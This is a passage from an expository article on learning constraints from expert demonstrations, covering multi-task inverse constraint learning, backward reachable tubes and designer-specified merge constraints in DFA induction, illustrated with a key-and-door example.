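Kim and colleagues' remedy uses demonstrations of several tasks that share a constraint. They tested it in a simulated maze where the robot could pass through walls but was penalised for doing so. The expert demonstrated ten tasks with different routes. From one task, the learner inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a constraint from each task separately and then combining the ten also failed. When the learner had to find one constraint for all ten tasks, it approximately recovered the real walls.

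The same idea would make the key-and-door machine more permissive. If another task in the building has the agent put the key back after opening the door, a demonstration might be kdk, which shows that a trace need not end in d. Carrying furniture through the door might give kddd. Both traces obey "no door before the key", so that rule would remain. A habit shared across the tasks would also remain, unless some task gives the expert a reason to break it.

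Even several tasks may not determine the constraint. Kim and colleagues' condition for recovering it exactly requires as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, which is 64 for a grid with 16 cells and four actions. They consider exact recovery too strong a goal and instead prove that, if tasks come at random from a fixed source, enough of them yield a constraint that works well on average for new tasks from that source.

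*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) adopts the multi-task method. But *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues, with theory and experiments, that inverse constraint learning recovers a backward reachable tube, the set of states from which failure has become unavoidable, rather than the true set of failures. For a car that must not hit a wall, these states include being near the wall and going too fast to stop. The learned constraint is therefore stricter than "don't hit the wall" and depends on the car's brakes, so it could be too strict for a car that stops faster.

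Kim and colleagues' constraints also depend only on the current state and action, so they can't express "no door before the key" unless the state records whether the agent has the key. *ILCL* (2025) instead learns constraints in temporal logic, which can refer to the order of events, and tests them by training agents under them in new, randomly generated environments.

### Rules from a designer

Someone who knows the task can also supply the missing information directly. State-merging learners already reject merges that contradict a recorded failure, and a designer can forbid others. Lambeau, Damas and Dupont (2008), in *State-merging DFA Induction Algorithms with Mandatory Merge Constraints*, also let the designer specify pairs of states that the learner must merge. By the inclusion theorem, a mandatory merge can only make the automaton more permissive, while forbidding a merge blocks one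 way it could become more permissive.

In the prefix tree for kd and kkd, the designer might forbid merging the start state with the state after k, since having the key matters. But the learner can still merge the start state with the state after kk. A d leads from that state to success, so the merged machine accepts d with no k before it, which breaks the rule.

The designer can close this gap by also requiring the states after k and kk to merge, since reaching for the key again changes nothing. The start state must now stay separate from both. If missing transitions mean rejection, every machine the learner can reach rejects all traces that begin with d. Two of these machines have only two states. One accepts repetitions of "one or more k's, then d", and the other accepts every trace that begins with k. If the recordings also label ε, k and kk as unfinished, the learner must end with "one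 or more k's, then d".

Lambeau and colleagues illustrate the benefit of mandatory merges with experiments modelled on the Abbadingo competition in DFA learning. They also point out that state-merging methods can take a pair of DFAs as input instead of lists of successes and failures. A designer could then use one small automaton to mark every trace that begins with d as a failure, without anyone having to break the rule to record those traces.
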